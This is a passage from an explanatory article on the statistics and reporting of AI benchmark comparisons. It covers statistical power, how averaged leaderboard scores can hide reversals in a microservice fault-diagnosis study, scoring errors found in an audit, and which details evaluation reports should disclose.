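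A non-significant result doesn't show that two models are equal. If s is the standard deviation of the differences across n independent items or groups, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.8s/√n. In the example, s is about 0.47, so a study with 101 tasks has that chance of detecting a gap of about 13 points. It would need about 700 tasks to have the same chance of detecting a 5-point gap.

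### When one average hides a reversal

A model can have the highest average score and still trail on the one kind of task a buyer cares about. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) measures how often this happens in fault diagnosis for microservices, which are applications made of many small programs that call one another. When such an application fails, a diagnosis method reads its monitoring data and ranks the likely causes.

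The study covered 16 methods on three families of benchmarks, RCAEval, OpenRCA and PetShop. Ten were published methods, three were simple rules added for comparison, and three were baselines that came with PetShop. The benchmarks contained 778 cases from 11 systems, where a system is one application or one pattern of traffic. None of the methods was a language model, but averaging scores works the same way for language models.

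For each pair of methods, Hu and colleagues calculated the difference in accuracy on every system. The margin is the average of these differences within a benchmark family, and the spread is their standard deviation. Two of the leads look much alike until the systems are separated:

| Comparison | Difference on each system | Margin | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARO minus CIRCA, RCAEval | +0.064, +0.144, +0.232 | 0.147 | 0.084 |
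| RCD minus BARO, PetShop | −0.154, +0.192, +0.375, +0.125 | 0.135 | 0.219 |

BARO beats CIRCA on all three systems. RCD beats BARO on three of four systems, but on the high-traffic one RCD diagnosed none of the 26 cases correctly. Of the 23 pairs of published methods, 15 had a margin larger than the spread, and 14 of those leads held on every system. Of the eight pairs with a smaller margin, six reversed on at least one system. The 95% interval excluded zero for only two of the reversals.

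Much of this pattern follows from the definition of a standard deviation. No value in a set of k can lie more than (k − 1)/√k standard deviations from the average, which is 1.15 for three systems and 1.5 for four. A lead of more than 1.5 times the spread therefore can't reverse on any of the three or four systems that went into it. The spread summarizes those systems well but gives little information about a new one. When Hu and colleagues left out one system at a time and chose between neighbouring methods using the rest, 8 of 36 choices were wrong, four with a margin above the spread and four with a margin below it.

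The audit also found errors in how the scores were produced. RCAEval supplies two versions of the input data for some systems, and its documentation matches one while its program reads the other. CIRCA led RCD by 0.315 and 0.240 on two applications with the first version, but RCD led by 0.096 and 0.091 with the second. All four intervals excluded zero. Another method, CausalRCA, failed under a newer version of a software library and returned the input file's columns in their original order, which the scoring script graded as an ordinary answer.

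Excluding failed outputs, by contrast, changed only one comparison between published methods, so it mattered much less than in EngTrace. A tester can't know the effect in advance and should calculate the scores with and without them.

An engineering benchmark can be split by branch, difficulty or kind of answer. The tester should choose the split before the run and keep the number of groups small, because splitting leaves fewer items in each group. EngTrace has 30 templates in each of five branches. Of 110 comparisons between two branches for the same model, only one was significant after correction, and gaps smaller than 3 to 19 points, depending on the model, could be noise. Hu and colleagues suggest reporting the pooled difference with its interval, the number of systems won, tied and lost, and the worst result. Readers can then see a possible reversal without relying on each group's score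 alone.

### What a report must state

Guidance on reporting has become more specific. BetterBench, a 2024 framework for assessing benchmarks, covered their design and documentation but not records of individual runs. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which is for tests of chemical and biological risks, reports should state the number of items and whether anyone compared the automatic grader with people or other graders. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide, AI 800-2, which has a section on analysing and reporting results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), goes further and calls for the scoring formula or code, the judge's version and prompt, the model's settings, confidence intervals and the extent of human checking.

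Current reporting falls far short of what a fair comparison needs. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing from 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

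The most useful missing item is a file that lists results for each question. Hu and colleagues examined 23 papers on fault diagnosis and could access the releases for 21. None included the outputs of every method on every dataset in its main comparison, so readers couldn't calculate the paired differences. One reason to withhold these files is that published questions can end up in training data, and ISED recommends keeping a large share of the test set private. A report can still publish question numbers, group labels and scores without the text, which is enough for a paired test but not for rescoring the responses.

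The table lists what a report should state, the comparison each entry makes possible, and what a reader can still claim without it.

| The report states | Comparison it permits | Weaker claim if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring code | Other models' responses, scored by exactly the same rule | The order of the models within this report |
| Tolerance, with rules for units and rounding | Accuracy on two numerical benchmarks, after rescoring both at one tolerance | The share of answers accepted under an unknown standard |
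| Rubric, with weights and any pass mark | Scores on the criteria that two rubrics share | Overall quality as these graders defined it |
| Judge version and prompt | New responses, graded in the same way as the old ones | The order of responses graded in the same run |
| Treatment of unreadable answers, with a count for each model | Scores recalculated under another benchmark's policy | An order that holds only where the gaps are too large for unreadable answers to explain |
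| Model version, provider, settings and tokens used | Models at similar effort | How each model did as this team happened to run it |
| Hand-graded sample for each model | Scores corrected for the judge's errors | Raw scores with an unknown bias |
| Per-item outputs, with scores and group labels | Paired tests, intervals that allow for related items, and results by task type; with the full text, rescoring under another rule | Two averages, with a wider interval for their difference |
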